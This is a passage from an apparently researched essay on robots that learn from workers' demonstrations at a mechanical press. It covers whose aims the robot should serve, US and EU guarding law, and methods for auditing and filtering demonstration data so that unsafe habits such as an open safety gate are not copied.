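Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMimic*, check movements in advance instead of correcting them one at a time. Their robot watches one video of a person doing a household task, such as putting something in a drawer, and divides it into steps. For each step, it considers several movements close to the person's own. Networks trained in simulation estimate the probability that each movement will lead to a particular kind of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a lost grip. The risk of a movement is the highest of these estimates:

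*Q*(*s*, *a*) = max(*Q*₁(*s*, *a*), *Q*₂(*s*, *a*), …)

The robot makes the movement with the lowest risk. If none looks safe enough, it goes back to an earlier position and tries something else, such as a different grip. Because the failures happen in simulation, the robot can learn about them without breaking anything.

SafeMimic would stop a robot from hitting the press with its arm, but probably not from running the press with the gate open. In a normal cycle with an open gate, the robot doesn't collide with anything or drop anything, so every estimate of risk is low. Like the other outside methods, SafeMimic protects only against the dangers that somebody thought to include, so the engineers would have to add "the press runs while the gate is open" to the list of failures.

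### Precautions that nobody wrote down

Skilled workers take many precautions that aren't in any rulebook. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues write that people follow constraints "too numerous and complex to be specified completely". Papadopoulos and Vouros add that experts often can't express their own constraints. The press worker might always wipe oil off a blank before lifting it, or wait for the press to stop vibrating before reaching in. A safety officer who wrote "close the gate before every stroke" might never have noticed either habit.

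Constraint inference is better suited to these precautions than to the gate rule. If every experienced worker waits for the vibration to stop, even though reaching in earlier would save half a second, the recordings meet the requirement of Scobee and Sastry's method that the gate recordings did not. A deployer could therefore write down the rules that workers often break and use the recordings to look for precautions they never skip.

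Someone who knows the work would still need to check the results. Scobee and Sastry note that if any combination of situations and actions could be forbidden, the best explanation of a recording is a rule against everything that nobody did. If every recorded worker was right-handed, a learner might infer that robots must not lift blanks with the left hand. Asking the workers would quickly correct that mistake.

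Pay can also lead workers to skip the precautions that are easiest to infer. The evidence for a precaution is strongest when workers take it even though skipping it would earn them more, but that is also when a bonus gives them the most reason to skip it. If even one worker starts to reach in half a second early, a method that requires perfect obedience will fail to learn that precaution too.

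## Choosing whose aims the robot should serve

Even if a developer knew exactly how much the press worker cared about the bonus, the danger and the tedium of working the gate, the developer would still have to decide whether the robot should act on any of this. Better inference gives a more accurate description of the worker, but it can't settle whom the robot should serve.

### Serving the demonstrator

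The best-developed case for serving the person who demonstrates comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the same payoff, the human's reward:

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and *θ* stands for the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a range of guesses about *θ* and narrows that range by watching the human.

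Serving a person's aims differs from adopting that person's reward function. A robot that observes that people want coffee in the morning should bring them coffee, not try to get some for itself. Likewise, a robot that adopted the press worker's reward function would protect its gripper as if it were a hand, even though the worker's hand, which the robot should protect, is no longer in the press.

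The approach is attractive because nobody has to write down the right objective in advance, the robot has a reason to keep learning, and the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1 from the robot's work.

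A worker who knew the footage would train a robot, and wanted that robot to be safe, might close the gate in every cycle and accept the smaller bonus. The worker in the recording was just doing the job and, like many of the garment workers near Delhi, may not have known what the camera was for. Leaving the gate open 80 times was therefore not an attempt to teach a robot to do the same.

Serving this worker also leads to strange instructions, which are a poor basis for running a press even though the wishes behind them are understandable. If the worker stays on to mind the robot and still earns the bonus on its output, the fear and tedium are gone and only the bonus remains, so a robot serving them should leave the gate open every time. If the factory has moved them to another job, they may not care about the gate at all. They may even prefer a slow robot that closes it, because a fast one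 threatens their friends' jobs.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made larger versions of the game solvable and dropped the assumption that the human is rational. Their robot still serves its user, but the theory doesn't require that user to be a shop-floor worker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the first player a "human or principal", so an employer could take the role. However, the game has only one such role, and they leave the case of several people with competing objectives to later research.

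### Serving the employer

Economists call whoever sets a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. On this view, the worker was the factory's agent, and the demonstration is faulty wherever the worker's aims differed from the factory's.

There are good reasons to treat the deployer as the principal. It pays for the robot, owns the press and sells the parts. It also knows things the worker doesn't, such as the scrap rate and the injuries at its other plants. A robot could also be a more faithful agent than a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that human agents have desires of their own, whereas a robot's aims diverge from the principal's only because its designers couldn't fully specify the right ones. The deployer can make a robot hurry without offering a bonus, so it can avoid the bonus's side effects.

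It is hard to work out what the employer wants, because the rulebook requires a closed gate but profit may favour an open one. Suppose each part earns the deployer 5 cents, and the press makes 400 parts an hour with the gate open instead of 300 with it closed. The open gate is then worth an extra $5 an hour. Suppose also that, with the gate open and no hands in the press, a flying fragment injures somebody nearby once in every 10 million strokes. That is about one injury in 25,000 hours, during which the open gate earns an extra $125,000. A deployer that expects an injury to cost it less than that, perhaps because an insurer pays most of the bill, makes money by leaving the gate open.

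Few managers would reason that way about a colleague's eye. A robot trained to maximise profit would behave as if they had.

### What instructions and recordings leave out

An employer can never quite write down everything it wants, as *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* explains (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation, and almost nobody can write one. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it omits the buyer's expectation that the peas won't be rotten. People can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

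Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard badly specified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable. The rule "Close the gate before every stroke" has a gap too. If a technician has an arm in the press to clear a jam when the robot starts its next cycle, a robot following the rule literally would close the gate on the arm. The person who wrote the rule didn't think it needed an exception, because no worker would close the gate on someone's arm.

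The recording doesn't fill this gap, since none of its 100 cycles shows a technician in the press. A longer recording would cover more situations, but it still wouldn't show what the employer would have said about each.

People handle gaps by relying on what everyone around them takes for granted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because breaking it doesn't reduce its reward. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, because she knows that she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and that she would feel ashamed. Lawyers call unwritten obligations, like the one to avoid the vase, implied terms.

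Whether a robot carrying boxes may break a vase in its way depends on the circumstances, so a fixed list of values wouldn't be enough to decide. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody minds about the vase, unless it is sacred, in which case even the patients may mind very much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want robots to predict how a community would judge an action and to count predicted disapproval against it.

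At the press, the answer depends on which community the robot's designers choose. Nobody on the shop floor objects to an open gate, so a robot trying to predict the workshop's disapproval would expect none. A court hearing an injured technician's case would probably disapprove. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say a robot should consult both customs and courts, which helps in the vase example but not when customs and courts conflict.

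They also suggest rewarding an AI system for the wider results of its work, which they compare to "selling the firm to the agent". The robot's reward could then include jams, stoppages and injury claims as well as parts. This would bring the reward closer to the deployer's full interests, but it would still leave out any harm from an injury that the deployer doesn't pay for.

### When workers obey every rule

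Work-to-rule protests show how much an employer's written rules can differ from the working practices it relies on. Workers in these protests do exactly what the rules require and no more. They carry out every slow check, including those that managers normally let them skip, and production falls. The employer can't easily discipline them, because they are following the rules.

At the press, a worker who joined such a protest would close the gate in every cycle, and output would fall from 375 parts an hour to 300. If the factory had promised deliveries based on 375 an hour, it would deliver a fifth less than it promised, even though the worker had followed every rule.

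Workers who protest by following every rule know which rules their employer relied on them to ignore. A robot that followed the whole rulebook would cause the same slowdown without knowing which rules those were, and a pay deal would not end it. On the phone production line Bernstein studied, such a robot would not have used the operators' quicker way of labelling covers.

The press owner may want closed gates and 375 parts an hour without having noticed that the press can't deliver both, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the owner secretly wants the gate open. An owner who wants both has no consistent intention about the gate for any learning method to discover. Somebody has to decide instead, and the deployer could either accept 300 parts an hour or buy a faster gate. At 375 parts an hour a cycle lasts 9.6 seconds, so a gate that took 0.6 seconds instead of three would satisfy both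 the rule and the delivery dates.

### Limits that the worker and the employer can't waive

The worker could accept the danger to their own hand, though the bonus meant that choice was not entirely free. But neither the worker nor the employer can accept a danger on behalf of the colleague at the next bench, which is the strongest argument for giving bystanders claims of their own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hold that a system should respect the values of people affected by its behaviour, as well as those of its designer and user.

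The recorded worker can also reasonably ask to know what the footage is for, to get a share of the money from its sale, and not to be punished if it shows them leaving gates open. But these claims aren't a reason for the robot to pursue the worker's aims, such as earning a bonus.

Bystanders' wishes can conflict too, and there is no neutral formula for combining them. The colleague at the next bench wants the gate closed, but another employee, worried that the factory will lose its main customer, might accept a tiny risk for more output. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to argue that any way of combining wishes depends on a collective judgement about which values to pursue, so it will always conflict with somebody's values.

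Safety law is one way to make that judgement. Legislators and regulators make it in advance and in public, and an employer can't set it aside because an order is late. But the law covers very little of the job. No statute deals with wiping oil off a blank. Some rules also stay in force after they have stopped being useful.

The positions lead to different behaviour at the press, particularly if the gate's motor fails and leaves it stuck open:

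| Whose aims or rules guide the robot | Ordinary cycle | Gate stuck open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator who still earns the bonus | Leave the gate open | Keep running |
| Demonstrator in another job | Unclear | Unclear |
| Employer, going by its rulebook | Close the gate | Stop |
| Employer, going by its profits | Leave it open if an injury costs under $125,000 | Keep running if an injury costs under $500,000 |
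| Colleague at the next bench | Close the gate | Stop |
| Law on press guards | Close the gate, in most cases | Stop, in most cases |

The profit threshold is higher when the gate is stuck because the alternative is making no parts. The press earns $20 an hour while it runs, or $500,000 over 25,000 hours.

The deployer has the best claim to decide what the robot makes and how fast, since it runs the factory. That doesn't entitle it to trade other people's safety for speed, so the gate should be a constraint rather than a term in the robot's reward. The worker's footage is then mainly evidence of how to do the job well, which is what the developer bought it for. This risks enforcing a pointless rule, like the one about gloves at the phone factory, but a deployer can openly review a rule that proves costly.

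### American rules on guards and lockout

In the United States, the employer is responsible for guarding a press, no matter who or what loads it. eCFR's *Mechanical power presses*, the federal government's online text of the rule, requires the employer to "provide and insure the usage of" guards or other protective devices on every operation. The only exception is for openings of a quarter of an inch or less. A gate that serves as the protective device must enclose the danger area before a stroke can start. The invented press can run with its gate open, so it would break the American rule if it had no other protection.

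The employer must also train operators and supervise them closely enough to ensure they follow the correct procedure. Oregon OSHA, a state regulator, advises that a single guard is adequate for most operations if the employer designs, installs and maintains it properly and, "most importantly", supervises its use. A manager who never calculated how much time a rate of 375 parts an hour allows for each part would find it hard to claim adequate supervision.

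Hydraulic and pneumatic presses fall outside that rule. For them, eCFR's *General requirements for all machines* calls for a guard wherever a machine's operation "exposes an employee to injury". A deployer that put a robot and a hydraulic press behind a strong fence could argue that the open gate exposes nobody. That argument fails if fragments can reach the next bench, because the general requirements also protect other employees in the area from hazards such as flying chips.

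A separate lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, covers the technician who clears jams. ISHN's *OSHA General Industry Machinery and Machine Guarding 1910 Subpart O 1910.212* (2017) lists it alongside the guarding rules. Workers generally have to cut off a machine's energy and lock the switch before servicing it, with some exceptions for minor jobs during production. For a robot that loads a press, that should mean isolating both machines, since a robot that still has power could close the gate on somebody's arm.

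None of these rules deals with behaviour that a machine learned from demonstrations. This hardly matters for guarding, because an employer fails in its duty if the gate is open when it should be closed, even if the robot learned this from an experienced worker. The duty to train operators fits less well, because it assumes that the operator is a person who can follow instructions.

### European rules, weeks before they change

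In December 2026, the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 still governs new machines. Its replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must use the Directive until then and only the Regulation from that date, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers. Some documents still give 14 January, which the EU later corrected, according to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*.

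According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the new Regulation allows a company to sell a machine or put it into service only if the machine meets the safety requirements in its intended use and in reasonably foreseeable conditions. A developer that trained a robot on footage from a factory with an output bonus would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen that the robot would copy workers' shortcuts.

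The part of the Regulation closest to learned behaviour is its list of high-risk products. An outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and thinks the term covers more than many engineers expect. It is therefore unclear whether the term covers a policy that learned from recordings and then stopped learning.

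The policy's purpose also matters. If an interlock keeps the press from running while the gate is open, the interlock performs the safety function and the policy only moves blanks. But if the deployer relies on the policy to make sure the gate is closed, the policy is arguably performing a safety function, and the stricter procedure could apply. This gives manufacturers a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to install the interlock.

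Until July 2026, robots of this kind were also due to come directly under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. An amending regulation then moved machinery out of those rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* attributes the move to concern about overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which include standards for training data. They could be the first EU machinery rules to cover the recordings that robots learn from, but only for AI that counts as high-risk.

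In the meantime, manufacturers still have to assess risks. Before the amendment passed, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised them to work from current technical standards and the state of science and technology until official standards for AI in machinery appear. For robots, those current standards include ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the safe design of the robot, which it treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the complete installation, here the press, the gate and the robot together, from design and commissioning to maintenance and disposal. The scope of each part depends on the kind of robot and the stage of its life, not on whether engineers programmed its movements or trained them from demonstrations.

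### Who answers for a copied violation

If a robot in an American factory runs a mechanical press with its gate open, the factory's owner answers to the safety regulator as the employer. The worker whose video the robot learned from is not answerable, since even when that worker left a gate open, the factory where the video was recorded was responsible. The guarding rules put no duty on the company that sold the video.

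In the EU, the manufacturer has to show that the robot is safe before selling it. A deployer that changes the robot later may have to do part of that work because, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the new Regulation also requires those who modify machinery to assess the risks. It is unclear whether a few hours of extra training on one workshop's footage would count as a modification. It probably should if the robot usually closed gates when it arrived and stopped doing so during the training.

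These duties are meant to prevent injuries. Whether an injured technician could also win compensation from the robot's maker, or from the company that supplied the footage, depends on each country's liability law. Any such claim would probably depend on what each company knew. The developer may have the recordings but not know the rules at the deployer's factory, and the deployer may not have seen the recordings.

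## Checking the recordings before training

The footage of the press contains 100 cycles of skilled work and 80 open gates, but no labels separate the skill from the habit of leaving the gate open. Methods that weigh demonstrators against each other during training still need someone to identify the good behaviour, and tests of the finished robot come after it has learned the habit. A developer can look for the open gates earlier by auditing the recordings, starting at the factory where they are filmed.

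### Recording the conditions of each session

For each session, somebody at the factory should write down the pay scheme, the size of any bonus, the output target, when a supervisor was nearby, and what the worker had heard about the camera. Without knowing the bonus and the target, nobody can tell how far the open and closed gates reflect the worker's own preferences.

The record should also include the worker's own account. At Pearl Apparel, human resources staff and the camera teams explained the filming differently, and a form that only the data company filled in would have missed one of those explanations. A developer that can still influence the filming should also ask for one shift on a flat wage and one with the bonus, so that engineers can compare the two.

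### Finding the gaps

Workers sometimes take their cameras off, so the auditor needs a second record that doesn't depend on the wearer. Suppose a counter on the press records 180 cycles in 28 minutes of running, and the footage shows 100 cycles in 16 minutes. The missing 80 cycles took 12 minutes, or nine seconds each, which is how long a cycle takes with the gate open. The worker therefore left the gate open in all of them, which makes the true rate of open-gate cycles 160 out of 180, or 89%, rather than the 80% in the footage.

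A rest during the gap would spoil this calculation, because it would make the missing cycles look longer and some of the gates look closed. A log with the time of every stroke would be better evidence than a total.

### Marking broken rules

A labeller in another country can see that a gate is open but may not know that it matters. The people marking breaches at the press could include an operator, who knows which rules everyone ignores, and the safety officer, who knows what the gate is for. They should mark the same clips separately before comparing notes, because a disagreement may mean the rule itself is unclear.

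They should also record what happened separately from why it happened. A recording can show that the press ran with the gate open, but "to save time" is a guess until somebody asks the worker. Workers will answer honestly only if their answers can't be used against them. Egolab's sample report for factories identified a "worst worker", and an audit that sent marks back to the employer under workers' names would encourage everyone to hide their shortcuts.

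Reviewers can find a common habit by watching a random sample of the footage. If a breach occurs in 1% of cycles, a sample of 300 cycles has a 95% chance of including at least one example and, at 9 to 12 seconds a cycle, takes an hour or less to watch. The sample should cover many workers and shifts, since one person's cycles resemble each other. It shows which habits exist, but finding every instance would take a sensor or a program that recognises the breach.

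### What a head camera can't show

A camera on the worker's head points away from the worker, so it usually doesn't show whether they are wearing goggles or ear protection. It shows which way the head is turned but not where the worker is looking. If the worker turns to the bin of blanks while the press comes down, the gate may be out of view when it matters. A colleague standing too close behind the worker doesn't appear in the recording.

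Other breaches happen before filming starts or leave no visible trace. Somebody may have skipped the morning's brake test or taped over the switch that detects an open gate. The most dangerous breach is probably a missing lockout. A technician who has cut the power and locked the switch looks much the same on video as one who hasn't, since both reach into a stopped press.

A robot doesn't need goggles, so it doesn't matter if a technician clears a jam on video without them. It does matter if the technician skips the lockout, because a robot trained on that video would learn to reach into a stationary press without learning that somebody must isolate it first. To find these breaches, the auditor needs a fixed camera, a sensor on the gate, the maintenance log or a conversation with the technician.

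### Deleting, relabelling or keeping a breach

Deleting every cycle with an open gate leaves 20 cycles with the gate closed. The deletion has to be thorough. If the markers catch 90% of the open gates, 8 remain among 28 cycles, and a robot that copies the proportions in those cycles leaves the gate open 29% of the time. A robot that always takes the most common action would still close it every time.

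Deleting bad cycles can also remove examples the robot needs. If the worker closed the gate only for crooked blanks, the remaining 20 cycles contain no flat ones. Cutting each bad cycle off at the moment of the breach is usually better because it keeps all 100 examples of picking up and seating a blank.

Relabelling keeps the whole cycle but changes what the robot learns from it. Engineers can tag the open gate as a bad example, for methods such as RECAP that train on both good and bad actions. They can also change the correct next action from "reach for the start button" to "reach for the gate handle". This change corrects only one moment, because the rest of the clip still shows an open gate, so the robot has to learn to close it from the other 20 cycles.

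Some breaches are worth keeping, such as the quicker way of labelling covers at the phone factory Bernstein studied. Before keeping such a shortcut, the auditor should find someone who can explain what the skipped movement was for, and record the explanation with the decision.

### Scores for skilled movement

Developers also filter demonstrations automatically, using scores meant to identify skilled work. Much of the research uses robomimic, a set of recordings from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Six people of differing skill remotely steered a simulated robot arm, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. When the arm was trained with a simple form of direct copying, it put a can in the right bin in 83.3% of attempts after learning from the two best operators and 56.7% after learning from the two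 weakest. On a harder task, putting a square nut on a rod, the figures were 58.7% and 22.0%.

Weak demonstrations weren't always harmful. Adding 100 of them to 100 good ones lowered the simple policy's success rate with the nut to 46.7%, but raised the rate from 66.0% to 73.3% for a policy that remembered recent moments. Weaker operators also took longer. The simulated tasks had no safety equipment such as a guard gate, so skill here meant only getting the job done well.

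Smoothness, one of the simplest scores, measures how evenly the speed of a movement changes, so hesitations and jerks lower it. A practised worker will tend to look smoother when skipping the gate than when closing it, because skipping it allows one sweep from the blank to the start button, while closing it adds a stop and a change of direction.

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested smoothness and six other scores on a simulated arm that had to carry an object to a goal. In one experiment, 40% of the demonstrations contained a deliberate error, letting go of the object partway. The smoothness score was higher for the sound demonstration than for the faulty one in only 24% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A policy trained on the smoothest demonstrations succeeded in 27.3% of attempts, compared with 36.0% without filtering and 62.7% with only sound demonstrations.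 With three training runs per condition, the drop from 36.0% could be chance, but filtering by smoothness clearly didn't help.

The best-performing score in that experiment, which compared each demonstration's path with its nearest neighbours, reached 48.0%. It worked because most demonstrations were sound, so the faulty ones stood out. At the press, the gate is open in most cycles, so the cycles with the gate closed would stand out instead.

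When the faults were shaky movements, truncated recordings and detours, a standard method for finding outliers raised the success rate from 55.3% to 71.3%, almost the 72.0% of a policy trained only on sound demonstrations. Automatic scores can therefore help detect clumsy work, but they may miss a fault like leaving a gate open, which needn't involve clumsy movement.

Consistency is hard to score. Bedi's two studies from June 2026 both include a score based on how much the actions vary, but one rewards more variation, as a sign of exploration, and the other rewards less, as a sign of reliable work.

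DemInf, from Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, combines both ideas. It estimates the mutual information between states *S* and actions *A*:

*I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *S*)

*H*(*A*) measures how varied the actions are overall, and *H*(*A* | *S*) measures how unpredictable they remain once the state is known. A demonstration scores well if the person's actions vary overall but are consistent in the same situation. DemInf compresses the images and movements, compares similar moments to estimate how much each one adds to *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *S*), and averages the results over the demonstration.

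Hejna and colleagues report that filtering with DemInf improved success on robomimic by 5 to 10%. On a real dish-rack task, where half the demonstrations included deliberate mistakes such as dropped objects or jerky motion, DemInf's ranking separated good demonstrations from bad ones as well as the true labels did. They acknowledge that DemInf can give high scores to long pauses, because somebody standing still is very predictable.

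A careful press worker's recordings could score lower for a different reason. Hejna and colleagues make the general point that people look unpredictable when they respond to something the camera can't record. A worker who closes the gate only for the 20% of blanks that feel crooked adds 0.72 bits of unpredictability at that moment, while a worker who never closes it adds none. The formula doesn't include danger, but it does reward variety, which the reach for the handle adds, so the careful worker's total could end up higher or lower.

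### When a quality score measures length

Some scores turn out to depend almost entirely on how long a demonstration lasts. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, a study from October, examined one that adds up the power of the arm's position signal over all frequencies, with lower totals counting as better. They show that this total equals

*T*² × (mean squared distance of the arm from the origin)

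where *T* is the number of recorded moments. The order of the movements drops out, so the score can't distinguish smooth motion from jerky motion. On the square-nut task, its ranking had a correlation of 0.999 with length, and both picked the same best 150 demonstrations out of 300.

At the press, a nine-second cycle would have a total about 44% lower than a 12-second cycle, because (9/12)² is 0.56. A developer who kept the best 80 cycles would keep all 80 with the gate open and none with it closed. A robot trained on the filtered footage would leave the gate open every time, which is a worse result than it would get from the raw footage.

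A demonstration's length does reflect skill in data like robomimic, so developers have a reason to use it. When Xu and colleagues selected the shortest quarter of the square-nut demonstrations, 60 came from the most skilled operators and only 3 from the least skilled. They also mention a recent robot-data project that groups T-shirt-folding demonstrations by duration and another that uses measures of smoothness and jerk.

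The benefits were modest, though. Xu and colleagues trained 267 policies in their main experiments and compared each filtered set with random selections of the same size and with the full data. On the nut task, the shortest half of the demonstrations gave 76.5% success, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for all 300. No filtered set did significantly better than the full data, although the results don't rule out small gains. One diversity-based filter that kept a quarter of the data lowered success to 41.7%, compared with 62.5% for a random quarter.

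The way researchers measure success can reverse the result. When Xu and colleagues first reported each policy's highest score during training, keeping only the shortest three-quarters of the recordings appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested the final version of the same policies over more attempts, success was 80.5% with all the data and 79.5% with the filtered set.

Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, found the same confusion with length in a simulated bowl-moving task. In the faulty demonstrations, the arm dropped the bowl and the recording ran to the 500-step time limit, while the sound demonstrations took about 325 steps. Five scores separated the two groups perfectly. After Bedi cut every demonstration to 324 steps, those five scores were correct for between 44% and 76% of pairs.

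At the press, the faulty cycles are the short ones. A score that looked perfect on the bowl task because it penalised length would therefore rank the press cycles in reverse order.

The same study shows that a detector that is better at finding faults does not always improve the robot more. Without filtering, the trained policy succeeded in 3.3% of attempts. Filtering with the best detector, which was right in 80% of pairs, raised that to only 13.3%, while filtering with a detector that was right in 64% of pairs raised it to 90.0%.

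The 90% figure is hard to explain. Only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were sound and each filter kept 60, so that policy was trained on at least 44 faulty ones. Some of the better scores also used sound demonstrations as a reference, which a developer would have to identify first. Still, the result supports Bedi's advice to judge a filter by the robot it produces, provided that developers check more than whether the robot finishes its tasks.

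The simplest way to use these scores at the press is to mark the breaches first, then compare closed-gate cycles only with each other. Among cycles that follow the rule, a shorter one probably reflects skill.

### Tracing results back to recordings

Influence functions estimate how a chosen result would change if engineers gave one demonstration slightly more or less weight in training, so engineers don't have to define skill in advance. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) applies them to robots.

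The engineers train a policy on all the demonstrations, run the robot repeatedly, and score each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. For each demonstration, they calculate how giving it slightly more weight in training would change the network's settings, accounting for the effect of all the other data. They then check whether that change would make the actions in each run more or less probable. They add points to a demonstration's total if it makes actions from successful runs more probable, and subtract points if it does so for failed runs. Finally, they remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals and train again.

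This can reveal problems that quality scores miss. In one of CUPID's experiments, a physical robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one-third picked it up first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. After CUPID filtered the demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. DemInf rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as lower quality, and the policy trained on its selection went back to sliding.

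Like the press, the bin has a common method that usually works and a rarer one that is more robust. But CUPID found the better method only because the common one failed during the test runs. If the researchers had tested with the original bin, sliding would have succeeded and earned points. Similarly, a run at the press with the gate open almost always produces a sound part.

Filtering with CUPID also raised success from 44% to 84% on a task of pulling a book from a shelf, and the real-robot experiments needed only 25 test runs each. Demonstrations that CUPID chose for small policies also improved π0, a VLA, and *ATHENA* (2026) adapts the calculation to π0 itself. CuraEval's version had weaker results. On the nut task, training on three-quarters of the data gave 82.0% success, compared with 79.7% for all of it, a difference that could be chance. Rankings based on three separately trained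 policies also agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.31.

*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, March 2026) uses a small set of good examples in place of test runs. A demonstration scores well if training on it would push the network in the same direction as training on one of those examples. For the can task, the researchers started with 100 successful and 100 failed attempts and used 10 further successes as examples. A policy trained on the filtered data succeeded in 99.2% of attempts, compared with 76.0% for the best rival filter. When a real arm had to grasp a banana, the figures were 86.7% and 56.7%.

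This method's results depend on the choice of examples. Ten cycles from the factory's highest earner would favour the open gate, and ten from a safety officer would probably favour the closed one. But the gate might hardly affect the ranking, because most of a cycle is the same either way and the method averages over all of it. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem with the can, since successful and failed attempts began with the same reach. They left the reach out of the examples, and an auditor could use only the seconds around the gate.

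### Making safety the target

The effect of the target is easy to calculate at the press, if the cycles look alike and the robot copies the proportions in the recording. Removing one open-gate cycle lowers the robot's open-gate rate from 80% to 79.8% (79 out of 99). Removing one closed-gate cycle raises it to 80.8% (80 out of 99). Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on what the engineers measure:

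| Target | Effect of removing an open-gate cycle | Effect of removing a closed-gate cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Sound part | None | None |
| Sound part, if the robot spoils 5% of cycles by fumbling the gate | −0.01 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Gate closed during the stroke | +0.20 percentage points | −0.81 percentage points |

If both methods always produce a sound part, the calculation doesn't distinguish open-gate cycles from closed-gate ones. If the robot sometimes fumbles the gate, the closed-gate cycles appear harmful, and engineers who remove the worst 20 demonstrations will remove every example of closing it. If they make a closed gate the target instead, the ranking reverses and they will remove the open-gate cycles first. Real estimates would be noisier, but the engineers' choice of target would still matter a great deal.

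A sensible target would count a run as a success only if the part is sound and the gate was closed. Injuries would make a poor target because they are too rare. If an open gate causes one injury in 100,000 strokes, a hundred test runs will almost certainly include none, and every recording will look equally harmless.

In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a safety target in simulation, replacing prediction error with a measure of how far a controller exceeds its limits, such as a room temperature range of 20 to 26 °C. They mixed faulty demonstrations into the training data for six small control tasks. When 10% of the demonstrations were faulty, the safety target identified them better on average than the standard calculation in all six tasks. For a swinging pendulum, it ranked 93% of pairs correctly, compared with 63% for the standard calculation. But each average came from three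 training runs, and some results varied widely between runs.

*Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Li, Li and Chen, 2026) applies a similar idea to a simulated mobile robot. The researchers trained a network to predict how dangerous each situation was, using samples from simulation rather than from people. They removed the 10% of samples that most increased the network's errors in high-risk situations. On a course with 16 obstacles, collisions fell from three to none.

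Neither study tested a robot arm or recordings of workers who break rules, but Lee and colleagues' work suggests how to do so. When they had no separate set of good examples for a cabinet-opening task, they ran the robot 20 times and got 5 successes and 15 failures. They scored each training demonstration by its similarity to the successes minus its similarity to the failures. Filtering the demonstrations by this score improved the policy. At the press, the failures could be the runs in which a sensor detects an open gate.

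All of this depends on some recordings showing the gate being closed. In a workshop where nobody closes it, removing any one cycle leaves the robot's open-gate rate at 100%, so no ranking can help. The developer would have to ask somebody to close the gate and record that.

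## Testing what the robot has learned

The robot still needs testing after an audit of the recordings. The audit may have missed some open gates, and a robot can also leave a gate open for reasons unrelated to the workers. The usual test counts finished tasks, so a robot that loads the press well but never closes the gate would pass.

### Finishing a task and finishing it safely

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often robots finish a task unsafely. They used two existing collections of simulated tasks, LIBERO for tabletop work and RoboCasa-365 for kitchens, without changing the tasks or the definitions of success. They checked each run against up to eight safety rules. For example, contact forces must not exceed 200 newtons, and objects that aren't part of the task must not move more than 5 mm.

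Fifteen tabletop policies each succeeded in more than 90% of their runs but broke at least one clause in 18% to 28% of runs. In the kitchens, each policy broke a clause in 38% to 56% of its successful runs. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 finished the most kitchen tasks, succeeding in 81.9% of runs, but ranked sixth of nine for safety.

The percentages depend heavily on the limits. Averaged over the kitchen policies, 46% of successful runs were unsafe. Halving the force limit raised that to 71%, and relaxing it to 500 newtons lowered it to 26%. The task itself may also cause some violations. When robots had to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a clause, so either the task requires hard contact or the limit is too strict for it. Likewise, if every robot left the gate open at one press, an engineer should first check that a gripper can work the handle.

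### Turning the gate rule into a formula

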